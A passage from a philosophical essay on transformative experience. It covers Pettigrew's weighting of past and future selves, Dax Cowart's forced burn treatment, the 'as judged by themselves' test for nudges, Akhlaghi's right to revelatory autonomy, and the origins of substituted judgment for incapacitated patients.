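In the Open for Debate piece, Pettigrew says that a person's duties to her other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room", and he does not claim that considerations like these yield exact numbers. Weights of 0.3 and 0.4 could both be reasonable for Joan. She may already have a settled view about how much her future opinions should count, which other people could learn by asking her. If she has no such view, Pettigrew's proposal does not make either verdict correct. The same indeterminacy arises when someone else influences the choice, as with nudges, to which Pettigrew has also applied his account.

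The way Joan describes her options can also affect the result. Pettigrew shows this with a decision about adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. How he would feel about each temperament depends on what he would have learned about her by then. If he lists only two outcomes, adopting and not adopting, then adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he lists Sophie's temperament and his own later beliefs separately, and gives his selves equal weight, adopting scores 0, even though he has not changed his mind. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves would care about. This works in principle, but if the year would be transformative, Joan is in a poor position to list what she would care about afterwards.

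### A common scale

The calculation also assumes that a score of 70 means the same for the Joan who has endured the year as it would for the Joan who hasn't. The usual way to measure utilities is to ask which gambles a person would accept. If Joan's worst outcome scores 0 and her best scores 100, an outcome scores 70 when she is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. If we multiply all her scores by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, they will describe her choices between gambles equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures equally well.

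So the later Joan's choices fit scores of 63 and 27, which are a tenth smaller, just as well as scores of 70 and 30. But the smaller scores change the average. With a weight of 0.3 on the earlier self, enduring now scores 6 + 44.1 = 50.1 and being spared still scores 54, which reverses the first verdict. The turning point falls from a third to about 0.13. A cut of just over 2% would have been enough to reverse the verdict.

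The choice of zero also matters. If we subtract 5 from both scores of the self who has endured, the score for enduring falls to 51.5 and Joan should stay. If we instead subtract 5 from both of her earlier scores, each option loses 1.5 and she should still go. Pettigrew explains that the earlier self is part of both futures, so a change in her zero cancels out, but each later self is part of only one.

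Diagonalism doesn't need weights, but it often needs a common scale. In Joan's case it favours enduring by 70 to 60, and that result would also flip if we took more than a seventh off the scale of the Joan who had endured. Bykvist's theory does better in the marriage dilemma because the woman would dislike one life and like the other, so we can see which life is better for her without knowing how strong the two attitudes are.

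Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale. One is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and her best outcome the same fixed number, say 100. He objects that a man could then raise the value of his lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures, since the ice cream would be further from the worst thing he could think of. The rule would also give a strange result in Joan's case. If these two lives were the best and worst that each self could imagine, enduring would score 0 before the year and 100 after it, while being spared would score 100 both times. Being spared would therefore win however little weight the earlier self had.

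The economist John Harsanyi suggested another method, in which one person imagines occupying different people's positions and ranks those positions. Joan would compare being herself now, at home, with being her later self after a year in the barracks. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this accurately when their values would change a great deal, and Paul thinks a transformative experience rules out this kind of imagining. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) are also doubtful about using such preferences to compare different people's well-being.

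Pettigrew's own solution, *matching intervals*, requires less. A person compares the change in how much she values one outcome with the gap she remembers between how much she valued two outcomes before. Before the year, Joan valued staying home 20 points more than going. Suppose she afterwards judges that the value she places on going has risen by two and a half times that gap. It has then risen by 50 points, from 20 to 70. If she makes another such comparison for a different outcome, the two comparisons together fix both the zero and the unit of her later scale.

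People can plausibly make rough comparisons like this. But if Joan had judged the rise to be 2.4 times the gap, the year would score 68 and the total for enduring would be 53.6, less than 54. Probably no one could reliably tell 2.5 times from 2.4 times. Joan could also make the comparison only after the year was over, too late to help her decide.

Even if Joan could not tell the difference, there might still be a fact about it. Pettigrew thinks strengths of desire are real, because they affect how disappointed people are when they don't get what they want and how much they will risk to get it. Harsanyi's example is a person who risks his life escaping from a despotic government so that he can go to university. Bykvist adds that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

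Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs (2015) with raising the alternative that even one person's selves may have no common scale. Each of Joan's selves would then have a ranking, but there would be no average to calculate. The self before the year would rank staying first, and the two later selves would each rank their own life first.

The everyday comparisons show that Briggs's alternative is probably too strong as a general claim. But they are rough, and they give little reason to think that some fact settles whether Joan's later score is 70 or 63. If no fact does, Pettigrew's method has no determinate answer in her case, even with the weights fixed. It can still have a determinate answer in other cases. If Joan would value the year at only 45 after enduring it, staying would score higher at every weight, even if we stretched her later scale by a quarter.

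### Whether later selves are other people

Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as third parties, and this objection would remain even if someone found the right weights and scale. A company's director balances the interests of people who are already there, but the tougher Joan will exist only if Joan goes, so staying home deprives nobody of a vote. Joan might also feel that she is deciding who to be rather than settling a dispute between strangers.

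Pettigrew can reply that he does not treat selves as strangers, since the weight he gives them depends on how closely they are connected. He supports this with Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who arranges to give the peasants the land he will inherit. Because he fears losing his ideals, he makes his wife promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel the gift. Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks that she should refuse, and that the older man cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. If so, a change of values can make someone's later self resemble another person in a way that matters morally. But the example does little to help Joan's family, because the wife should keep her promise to the young man however glad the older man would be to have the land.

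Paul's objection is most persuasive when someone uses the average to say what Joan prefers. With a weight of 0.3 on the earlier self, the average is one point higher for going. But Joan now prefers staying by 20 points, and if she stayed she would prefer it by 50. Only the self that the training would produce would prefer going, by 40 points. Joan could still decide to go out of fairness to that self, as people sometimes vote against their own interests for the sake of others. If her family calculated the average and told her that she wanted to go, they would be relying on weights and a scale that they had chosen.

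## Dax Cowart: glad to have survived, opposed to the treatment

Joan is imaginary, so nobody can ask her afterwards what she thinks of her family's decision. Dax Cowart was a real burn patient whose doctors treated him for more than a year against his stated wishes. He lived for more than forty years after that and often spoke in public about the treatment.

### The explosion and the fourteen months

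On 25 July 1973, Cowart and his father were looking at land in East Texas that his father hoped to buy. Cowart was 25 and had flown cargo planes for the Air Force in Vietnam. Neither knew that a propane pipeline was leaking near their parked car, and the gas exploded when they tried to start the engine. The New York Times, in *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients’ Rights, Dies at 71* (2019), reports that he ran almost half a mile through the fire and asked the first person he met, a farmer, for a gun so that he could kill himself. The farmer refused. His father died in an ambulance, and Cowart went to the burn ward at Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas.

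The fire burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body (65% according to Gerrek's 2018 paper *Getting Past Dax*, 68% according to an NYU film guide). He lost both eyes and all his fingers except part of his left thumb. Staff disinfected his burns by lowering him into a tank of bleach solution. He said that even after heavy doses of morphine, it felt "as if alcohol was being poured over raw flesh".

The treatment lasted fourteen months, though accounts differ on where he spent them. Gerrek counts six months in hospital and eight in rehabilitation. Parsi and Winslade, in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters*, describe eight months at Parkland, a brief stay at a rehabilitation hospital in Houston, and then the burn unit at John Sealy Hospital in Galveston. In Houston he refused further treatment and the doctor accepted his refusal, but his mother and lawyer took him to Galveston against his will.

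The Galveston doctors asked a psychiatrist, Robert White, to assess whether Cowart was competent to decide. White found that he was, and so did a second psychiatrist, but the treatment continued with his mother's consent. White's filmed interview with him became the 1974 documentary *Please Let Me Die*. Cowart also tried to get legal help, but the lawyer handling his injury claim would not help him stop the treatment, and the staff would not let him use the ward telephone. White eventually found him another lawyer, who visited once and never contacted him again, and no court ever ruled on Cowart's refusal.

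After Cowart left hospital, he was depressed, slept badly and twice tried to kill himself. He later said that it took seven years before life became really worth living, and he dated the change to 1980, when White helped him to sleep. Winslade writes in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that the depression lasted nearly ten years. Cowart studied law by listening to recordings, because he could not see print or feel Braille, and graduated from Texas Tech University in 1986. He practised law and campaigned for patients' rights until shortly before he died in April 2019, aged 71.

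### What he was and was not glad of

People often asked Cowart whether he was glad, in the end, that his doctors had ignored him. The question combines several issues on which he had different views.

At the end of *Dax's Case*, a second documentary (1984 by most accounts, 1985 according to NYU), Cowart said he was glad to be alive. In November 1996 he debated his case in public with Robert Burt, a law professor at Yale, and the Hastings Center Report published the exchange in 1998 as *Confronting Death*. He told the audience he thought he was happier than most people. He wrote poetry, had taken up karate and had climbed a fifty-foot utility pole on a rope. He freely admitted that he had been wrong to believe, in hospital, that life would not be worth living if he was blind and disfigured.

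When someone in the audience asked Cowart whether he was glad to have gone through the treatment, he said no, because the pain had been "pure hell".

Cowart did not endorse the doctors' decision to override him. He was grateful that they had honestly believed they were acting in his interest, but not that they had fought his request to die. He thought that using his present happiness to prove the doctors right amounted to saying that the end justifies the means.

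Cowart said that several times a year he asked himself whether, knowing what he now knew, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die if the same thing happened again. His answer was always "a resounding yes". This doesn't establish that he would refuse again, because a person can want the freedom to refuse and then decide not to use it. His closing words in *Dax's Case* leave the same question open, since he says only that he would not want anyone to *force* him through it again. Other remarks suggest that he would have used the freedom. Pecorino (2002), in *Rights, Truth and Consent*, reports that he still wished the doctors had let him die and that he thought the pain had been far too great to justify the treatment. So he would probably have refused again if the pain had been the same.

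So Cowart may not have had later gladness at all. When he said that it felt good to be alive, he was comparing his life in 1984 with losing it. The alternative to the treatment was death in 1973 or 1974, which would have spared him months of pain and the bad years that followed. He could be glad to be alive in 1984 and still think that surviving was not worth what he went through.

Cowart went on counting the pain heavily, although most people, like Parfit's patient, care less about pain once it is over. He said that the mind mercifully blocks out much of it, so if his memory was distorted, the distortion probably made the treatment seem more acceptable than it had been.

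Cowart objected to the doctors partly because of the pain, but he also held that nobody may treat a competent adult without consent, and that freedom includes the right to make wrong choices. He could therefore believe both that he had misjudged his future and that the doctors should have let him act on that misjudgement. Chwang's man who missed the doomed plane has the same attitude to the gang. Cowart's case is harder for the people who intervened, because they meant to save his life and succeeded, and he still thought they had wronged him.

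### A refusal that lasted

The most direct reading of this history is that there was a fact about what Cowart wanted, and his doctors ignored it. He first asked to die within minutes of the explosion and was still asking when White interviewed him in Galveston. He physically fought the staff as hard as he could. In 1984 and in 1996, he still thought he should have been free to refuse treatment, and Winslade reports that he expressed the same views in a film made around 2013.

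Unlike the students' answers about the poetry reading, Cowart's answer lasted for decades, even after he had learned what the treatment and life after it were like. He had been very wrong about life after treatment, and if his refusal had depended on that mistake, he should have withdrawn it once he knew better. He explained that he did not because the pain had been his overriding reason, and his future quality of life was "a distant second".

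The interview from 1974 complicates this. In a passage that Burt read aloud to the audience, White asks how Cowart now feels about his wish to stop treatment. Cowart says that he might feel differently if he could walk and do other things normally, that being blind is "one big factor", and that he does not want to go on "as a blind and a cripple". But twenty-two years later he said that the future had not been his concern in hospital. Someone who has come to think well of life with a disability may well forget how much he once dreaded it. So he stood by the refusal, but his reasons for it may have changed, in which case his later verdict was partly a new judgement that happened to agree with the old one.

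A sceptic might add that the treatment itself produced Cowart's later verdict by turning him into a campaigner for patients' rights. Rawls had a similar suspicion about the psychiatrist's patient. The suspicion is weaker here, because Cowart objected before the treatment had changed him, and the people who treated him hoped for the opposite verdict.

### Burt's doubts

Burt agreed that the decision ultimately belongs to the patient, but he disagreed about how soon a doctor should take a refusal as final. He thought a doctor who hears "I don't want treatment" should ask why, explore the patient's reasons and argue with them, stopping only at what he called "the end of the day".

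He had reasons to doubt an early refusal from Cowart. Cowart had been very physical before he suddenly became disabled, and he still saw disability as able-bodied people often do. His mother recalled him saying that he would only be able to sit on a street corner and sell pencils. He was also in terrible pain and had just lost his father. A listener could not easily tell whether his refusal reflected a settled preference, a false belief about his future or a despair that might lift.

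Charles Baxter oversaw much of Cowart's care at Parkland. According to the Times, he did not think that "I want to die" showed what Cowart really wanted, and he compared Cowart to a child who does not want an injection but holds out his arm for it. Baxter was claiming to know of a hidden preference that contradicted the stated one, which is hard to believe of a patient who physically fought his treatment.

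There is better evidence that Cowart might have changed his mind. He refused surgery on his hands because earlier operations had hurt so much. A medical student who visited him every day asked about his reasons, and the director of the burn ward then promised Cowart as much pain relief as was safe. Cowart agreed to the surgery, and the director kept his word. In *Dax Cowart died*, a physician's memoir of hearing him speak, Abbott (2019) adds that Cowart began to cooperate with some treatment only after a night nurse told him firmly that the burns would not kill him.

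These episodes do not show that he was ambivalent about dying, because in each case his options had changed. He could consistently prefer death to treatment at that level of pain, prefer surgery with good pain relief to a useless hand, and prefer to heal well once he knew he was going to live.

He also told the 1996 audience that "maybe" he could have been persuaded to accept treatment if he had been free of pain and had much better professional support. Nobody offered him treatment on those terms in the first weeks. His answer could have depended on who made the offer and how, as the hand surgery depended on a friendly student. There may have been a fact about how he would have answered that he could no longer recover, or there may have been no such fact. This is the one place in his history where an indeterminate preference seems plausible.

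Burt's doubts also justify much less than what was done to Cowart. Burt wanted time to bring the pain under control, and said that if a doctor tried and failed, it would make sense to accept the refusal of treatment. Cowart replied that an hour had been "an eternity" for him. With pain like his, he would have allowed the doctors no more than a day. Without that urgency, he would accept weeks or even months of discussion, but not years. He worried that doctors would always use the maximum time allowed.

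Neither man was defending fourteen months of forced treatment. Burt said the interview with White took place just a few months after the accident, but Cowart said nobody called in a psychiatrist until he had been in hospital for almost a year. In Parsi and Winslade's chronology, the interview also took place at least eight months after the explosion, by which time his refusal was no longer an early one.

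### A change he did not choose

Unlike Paul's prospective parent and Ullmann-Margalit's Edward VIII, who choose the experiences that change them, Cowart chose neither the explosion nor the treatment. In *Grief and other unchosen transformative experiences*, Markovic studies cases of this kind, including illness, accident, bereavement and war. People do not decide whether to have these experiences, which alter their values and habitual expectations. They struggle to go on acting at all when their usual ways of thinking and acting no longer work. Markovic argues that they become agents again through *sense-making*, in which they work out what their new circumstances mean for them in practice by acting in them.

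Cowart's recovery fits this description well. In the years after the accident he depended on other people for almost everything and felt "more or less like a caged animal". He then built a career without sight or fingers, and much of it concerned the control over his body that he had lost in hospital. He changed his name from Donald to Dax because he could hear the new name more easily.

Sense-making can explain how a person comes to value her life after a terrible event without giving her a reason to approve of the event. A widow who builds a good life on her own need not be glad that her husband died. Cowart lost agency through both the explosion and the treatment, and he judged the two losses differently. The explosion was an accident, but other people chose the treatment, so he could ask them to justify it. Rebuilding his life did not mean he accepted their justification.

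Silver, in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people who have the choice have a right not to undergo transformative experiences, because they are entitled to stand by the selves they have made. This right would give authority to Cowart's wish as a young man not to live blind, even though he was mistaken about what such a life would be like. But the right does not fit his case well, because the explosion had already destroyed the life he wanted to keep, and refusing treatment could not restore it.

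The ordeal changed Cowart's work, his abilities and his opinion of disabled life, but he still objected to having been made to undergo it. A doctor who predicted in 1974 that he would one day be happy would have been right, though it took about seven years, but the same doctor would have been wrong to expect him to approve of the decision. If the doctors were counting on what Dworkin calls future-oriented consent, Cowart did not give it.

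### Other burn patients

Gerrek thinks that doctors and ethicists have paid too much attention to Cowart, and describes another burn patient, Andrea Rubin, whose verdict was very different. Rubin was 49 when her car caught fire in 2014. She had burns over 58% of her body and lost her right arm below the elbow. Doctors sedated her for about two months, during which her father consented to treatment while her friends begged the team to let her die. Rubin says her friends were right that she would have refused treatment if she could, but that the team would have been wrong to obey her.

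Rubin therefore endorses a decision that went against what she believes she would have wanted. But unlike Cowart, she never refused treatment once she was awake, so nobody overrode a refusal she had made herself. She also felt that the nurses managed her pain well, and Parsi and Winslade point out that forty years of medical progress separate the two cases. Cowart might have judged his treatment less harshly if it had been like hers.

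Rubin doubts that patients with injuries like theirs can make such decisions in the early stages. Gerrek cites a study that supports Rubin, in which researchers interviewed six burn survivors two to nine years after injuries that covered an average of 61% of the body. All six thought informed consent had been unrealistic at first, and none thought withdrawing treatment would have been right for them. Two still thought the decision belonged to the patient, though doctors should discourage withdrawal. The study could include only survivors, and it cannot show how many patients would still have refused treatment after a year, as Cowart did.

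Gerrek warns that if we listen only to Cowart, we could lose "good and happy lives". That is a serious risk, but Cowart had a good and happy life and still denied that this settled whether the doctors should have saved him by force.

Cowart's case shows that someone can come to value a life and still reject the decision that gave it to him. It does not show how many patients would agree with him, or whether he would have condemned forced treatment as strongly if it had hurt less. Doctors also cannot use it to tell in advance which patients will judge as he did. Cowart doubted that a physician could ever be absolutely sure that a patient's wish to die would last. Parsi and Winslade quote a burn doctor in Alabama who said of his patients, "They all want to die, and I just ignore them." Rubin's later judgement would have supported that doctor's approach, but Cowart's would not.

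## Laws and nudges judged by the people they change

A government can change thousands of lives with less force than Cowart's doctors used to override him, by deciding what happens to people who do nothing. Suppose a country enrols everyone who leaves school at eighteen in a year of national service. Recruits live in barracks, get up at five and work long shifts in care homes and on flood defences. Anyone can opt out without giving a reason by returning a one-page form by the end of June. Imagine that Joan and her cousin left school under this law. Joan does not want to go, but she is careless with forms. Her cousin does not lean either way.

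A default like this is a *nudge*, a term the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous in a 2008 book. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

### Leaving the standard with the person

Many nudges easily pass the test. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad to get them. Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which finds a route to the destination the driver has chosen. He accepts that they are mildly paternalistic, and the purpose of the test is to limit what a paternalist may do.

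Nudges that help people control themselves also pass the test. Ted wants to stop smoking but manages to only when cigarette packets carry pictures of diseased smokers. The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of the test, agrees that it works for people like Ted, but doubts that many people would admit to a self-control problem. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control.

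Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, give two reasons to let people's own judgments decide. Doing so respects those judgments, and it may promote people's welfare, because they are in a unique position to know whether a choice has made them better off. The second reason resembles John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that ordinary people know far more about their own good than anyone who might overrule them. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, accepts this as a general rule but points out that choosers must also predict how they will feel, and may do so badly.

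An ordeal makes that prediction especially hard, so Joan at eighteen has less of the advantage Mill had in mind than when she orders lunch. She would know much more after the year. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) quotes a 2019 draft in which Paul and Sunstein describe the test as whether people think, after a nudge, that it has made them better off.

Pettigrew adds that the question is hypothetical, and that we should imagine the person answering with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning. She is a little like the Ideal Advisor, except that she judges only from the life she has led. Correcting the later Joan's mistakes would not remove her new love of endurance.

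Someone can be glad of a choice without being glad that the government steered her towards it. Pettigrew thinks we should ask her about the steering too, because otherwise nudging people who would rather make their own mistakes could pass the test. Cowart drew a similar distinction about his treatment.

### Happy either way

Paul and Sunstein argue that the test is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. Sunstein's 2017 paper describes smaller cases with the same structure. Mary's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, and she prefers it, but she would prefer an expensive plan with fuller cover if that were her default. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. He has the operation if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, but he refuses if the doctor advises against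 it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Both will agree that they are better off, whichever way we nudge them.

Joan's cousin is in Mary's position. Whether the default sends him to the barracks or leaves him at home, he will probably be glad of it. Joan is more like another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, who enjoyed talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. He now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Jonathan had a clear preference and the nudge reversed it, so the result of the test depends on whether we ask him before or after the nudge.

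The test can therefore be indeterminate even when the person's preference is definite. Joan knows what she wants at eighteen. The test does not settle her case because she has two definite preferences that conflict, and it does not specify which one counts. The cousin is the only one who may have no preference for the ministry to discover.

Suppose the ministry surveys people a year after their service and 90% are glad they went. The policy passes the test of the recruits' own judgment, but the opposite policy might have passed too, because if staying at home had been the default, 90% of those who stayed might have been glad of that. The policy would fail if most recruits wished they had stayed at home. Sunstein makes this point about Gretchen, whose employer puts salads at the front of the cafeteria. She comes to like them, but if she had disliked them, the new layout would have failed.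 The test can therefore rule out some policies, but it can't show which of the rest is best.

The recruits' approval may also count for less because the year helped to produce it. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) discusses "neuroscaping", deliberate intervention in what people experience, and describes later contentment as "part of the outcome to be judged, not an independent audit of it". Someone who gets rid of her anxiety, for example, might stop valuing the caution it gave her. The paper recommends keeping disagreements between earlier and later evaluations open for reconsideration. The ministry could do this cheaply by asking school leavers for their views in June and keeping the answers beside the later survey, but it would still have to decide what to do when the two disagreed. Sunstein shares some of the worry, recalling the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero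 loves Big Brother, but he still thinks it highly relevant whether people approve of the outcome afterwards.

### Letting welfare break the tie

For cases like Mary's, Sunstein thinks we must ask directly which outcome is better for people, although he also suggests looking at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. Paul and Sunstein likewise say that welfare may resolve the indeterminacy in life-changing cases, "despite serious questions about incommensurability". Sunstein (1994), in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, calls goods *incommensurable* when people do not assess them along a single metric.

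The service year shows why this is difficult. A recruit might gain stamina, friends from the other end of the country and the knowledge that she can care for a dying stranger. If she stayed home, she might have a year's wages, a last year with her grandfather and time to play in a band. To say which year is better for her, the ministry has to weigh these goods against each other, deciding, for example, how much stamina would make up for missing that year with her grandfather.

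The ministry could avoid the problem by measuring only how happy people are, but Sunstein objected in 2020 that purely hedonic accounts of welfare ignore much of what people legitimately care about. He also criticized the main alternatives, arguing that preference-based accounts neglect people's biases and some ingredients of any good human life, and that lists of objective goods tend to underplay how much reasonable people differ. In Joan's case, a preference-based account would also return the ministry to the question of which preferences to use.

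Some comparisons are still possible when goods are incommensurable. If one recruit in fifty drowned while repairing flood defences, the ministry could tell that the year was bad for recruits without deciding how much stamina is worth in wages. It would judge this by the recruits' welfare, since the survivors might still approve of the year. If the year was merely hard, and changed people in ways that some would welcome and others would not, measuring welfare would probably not settle whether it was good or bad for them.

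In the 2020 paper, Sunstein recommends a working presumption that regulators respect people's choices about their own lives, provided the choices are informed and free of bias. Strong evidence about welfare, such as a risk of early death, can overturn it. The presumption would protect Joan if she returned the form, but it would not help her cousin, who has made no choice.

### Asking before and after

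Pettigrew tries to repair the test. He imagines a childless man who slightly prefers to stay that way. Talking to parents has convinced the man that if he adopted a child, he would bond with it and vastly prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad, so the nudge would pass the original test. Pettigrew thinks it should fail, because the government would have steered the man away from his own ends, knowing that this would change them.

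One remedy is to allow a nudge only if people approve of it both before and after. This rule would protect Joan, who disapproves beforehand, but Pettigrew gives a counterexample. Another childless man values being a parent at 128 and being childless at 120. If he became a parent, he would value them at only 12 and 8. He would therefore approve of the nudge both times, even though it would move him from a life he valued highly to one he barely valued.

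Pettigrew keeps the rule of asking twice but changes what each answer is based on. Instead of the values a person holds at that moment, he uses his weighted average across selves. Suppose the second man gives his present self three quarters of the weight. Before the decision, the averages are:

- becoming a parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 96 + 3 = 99
- staying childless: 120, because his values would not change

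The nudge fails in this case, as it should. The first man values being childless at 12 and being a parent at 8, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, becoming a parent scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and staying childless scores 12. The nudge passes in his case, both before the decision and afterwards, when he would give more weight to his values as a parent.

Pettigrew accepts this result, even though he used the same nudge to discredit the original test. On his view the man should be choosing by the average anyway, so the government is helping him do what he has most reason to do. This position is consistent, but it gives a great deal of power to a self that the nudge creates. With these numbers, the nudge passes whenever the later self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight, and Pettigrew thinks people are normally obliged to give every future self at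 least some weight. A service year that turned recruits into zealots would pass more easily than one that left them mildly pleased.

The repaired test is more protective in Joan's case. Suppose her selves value the service year as they valued the year of training in the earlier table, and Joan always gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is judging.

| When Joan judges | Enduring the year | Being spared |
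|---|---|---|
| Before | ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 70 = 32.5 | ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 60 = 45 |
| After | ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 70 = 57.5 | ¼ × 40 + ¾ × 60 = 55 |

She would approve of the default afterwards but not beforehand, and the nudge passes only if she approves both times. If she gave her present self only a quarter of the weight from the start, she would approve both times. The nudge might therefore pass for a classmate who feels the same about the year but uses different weights, yet the ministry has to set one default for the whole country.

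Pettigrew admits that the weights are hard to discover. A government could listen to what people say about their future selves and look at their past choices. If Joan says she does not recognise herself in the person she would become, that is good evidence that she gives that person little weight. He points out that governments need the same information for ordinary policies. Whether the government may nudge a worker to raise her monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 depends on how much she cares about her retired self. If she and the government disagree about how much it is rational to care, he thinks the government should nearly always use her view, unless she holds it only because of misleading evidence.

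### When nobody has set the weights

Some people have never considered how much their future selves should count, so they have no weights to discover. In the first of two cases Pettigrew distinguishes, a person would settle on certain weights if she thought about it. The government may then nudge her in line with those weights, provided it has strong evidence of what she would decide. That evidence will mostly be statistical, and some people may feel that relying on it treats them as the product of their characteristics. Pettigrew replies that we can predict that nearly everyone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain and still accept that they choose freely.

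There may also be no evidence of what people prefer, and they may have no preference. Pettigrew thinks a government should not nudge people towards a transformative experience in that situation. He first considers whether the nudge would violate their autonomy. On a common account, which he credits to Gerald Dworkin, people are autonomous if on reflection they endorse their ends and the way they came to have them. Someone nudged into becoming a parent would endorse both, so on this account the nudge does not violate their autonomy. Pettigrew objects instead to giving a government the power to form its citizens' ends whenever they have none, which is something like letting it put party propaganda in schools.

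The objection clearly applies to the service default. Joan's cousin has no settled view, and the year of service would give him one that the state had chosen. The objection also does not require the claim that he secretly wanted to stay at home.

But the ministry has to do something with people who don't return the form. If it leaves them at home, the cousin will grow attached to his life there. A defender of Pettigrew could answer that leaving someone alone differs from putting him through a programme designed to change him, and it does differ when the programme is meant to build character. The ministry could also abolish the default and require everyone to tick "yes" or "no", but the cousin's answer might then depend on whether the brochure opened with the mountains or the timetable. It could print half the brochures with the mountains first and half with the timetable first, so that it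 at least didn't choose which way he leaned.

### Standing back

The tests so far depend on whether a change would be good by the person's own standards. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, Akhlaghi thinks that other people usually cannot know this and should not base their decisions on it. He asks when someone may try to stop another person from making a transformative choice. For example, Jill has won a scholarship to a distant university, and her sweetheart Jack, who wants to spend his life in their village, considers trying to stop her.

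Akhlaghi rejects three possible grounds for Jack to interfere with Jill's choice about university: that going would be bad for her, that interfering would be in her best interests, and that going would not maximise her expected utility. Nobody can know beforehand what university would be like for her, and the last two grounds leave open whether the interests of the present or the future Jill should count. If permission depended on knowing what the experience would be like, Jack could never have good reason to think he was allowed to interfere with a transformative choice, but Akhlaghi thinks people are sometimes allowed to.

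Akhlaghi proposes a right to *revelatory autonomy*, the right to decide for oneself whether to find out, by making a transformative choice, how one's life will go and who one will become. This right gives moral force to Paul's idea of choosing for the sake of discovery. He bases it on the value of self-making. Jill cannot control who she will become, but she can decide for herself whether to find out. Because the right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, nobody has to work out what her future self would want.

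Other people have a matching duty not to interfere, which stronger moral considerations can outweigh. In one of Akhlaghi's extreme examples, we may stop someone from going on a killing spree to discover who it would make him, because killing people is wrong. In another, we may stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of her body to discover who she would become, because this protects her from gratuitous harm. The duty is stronger the more likely a choice is to change someone's core values, so keeping Jill from university needs much more justification than keeping her from her first cheeseburger.

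Akhlaghi counts force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion as interference. Arguments respect a person's ability to reason, but they can come so early or so forcefully that she has no chance to think for herself, or come from someone who pretends to know what the experience would be like for her. This standard is so demanding that an ordinary conversation between friends could easily breach it. But it gives a reason to object to a brochure that promises every school leaver "You'll be glad you went", since the ministry does not know that Joan will be glad.

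The right most clearly protects a school leaver who wants to serve and whose mother is trying to talk him out of it. Its application to Joan is less clear. Akhlaghi sometimes describes a right to decide *whether* to make the discovery, which would include refusing, but the duty he derives from it covers only people who choose to undergo the experience. The value of self-making seems to support refusal just as strongly, and Silver's right not to undergo transformative experiences, discussed in Cowart's case, would cover it directly. If so, a default that sent Joan to the barracks because she lost a form would be hard to defend, since she would be formally free but would be sent through carelessness when the decision should be hers.

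The state could still argue that something outweighs her right. If towns would flood without recruits, Akhlaghi would accept that kind of reason, because it concerns harm to other people. The argument would not rely on the recruits being glad later.

### Whether a special right is needed

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree with Akhlaghi that people interfere too readily in each other's transformative choices, even if only by trying to persuade, but they deny that he has discovered a new right. They complain that he asserts the right is highly plausible without arguing for it at much length, and that he gives no independent argument for the duty.

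They also argue that the right does no better than its rivals on the problem of knowledge. Akhlaghi's own exceptions support this point. To stop the friend who wants to cut off half her body, we have to judge that the result would harm her, without knowing what it would be like for her or whether she would come to value it. To decide how strong the duty is in Joan's case, we have to estimate how much the year would change her. Such estimates are often reasonable, but then it is unclear why the rejected answers can't rely on them too.

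Their other main criticism is that the right covers the wrong choices. Many transformative choices are not ones a person could have a right to make. Having a child with a woman would transform a man, for instance, but he has no right to decide it without her. A right defined by transformation also leaves out many choices that deserve the same protection but are unlikely to transform anyone.

The service year illustrates the second half of this criticism. The year will probably not transform a classmate of Joan's who has already worked two winters on a trawler, so revelatory autonomy gives him almost no protection. Yet if the ministry takes a year of his life because he missed a deadline in June, he has much the same complaint as Joan, that nobody asked him, and they can both make it without predicting who they would have become.

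## Patients who cannot speak: what they would have wanted

The ministry could ask Joan what she wanted, but doctors cannot ask a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia, and the treatment they could give may itself be an ordeal. Dax Cowart was able to tell his doctors to stop, though they overrode him. When patients cannot speak, somebody else has to work out what they would say.

When a patient cannot decide, a *surrogate*, often a relative, decides for them. Under the rule of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if able to decide. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström 2007) compares this rule with two others, in which the surrogate either follows instructions the patient left while still competent or does whatever best protects the patient's interests. Few people leave instructions, and the best-interests rule lets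 others decide what is good for the patient. Substituted judgment is popular because it seems to let patients go on governing their own lives.

The rule began in nineteenth-century England, where relatives of a rich "lunatic" sometimes asked for a share of the income he did not need. The law did not allow simple gifts from his estate, so judges asked whether he would have made the gift if he had been of sound mind. According to Broström, some courts asked what the particular man would have done, and others asked what any reasonable lunatic would have done. Courts later extended the rule to people who had never been of sound mind, and then to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment.

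### Joseph Saikewicz

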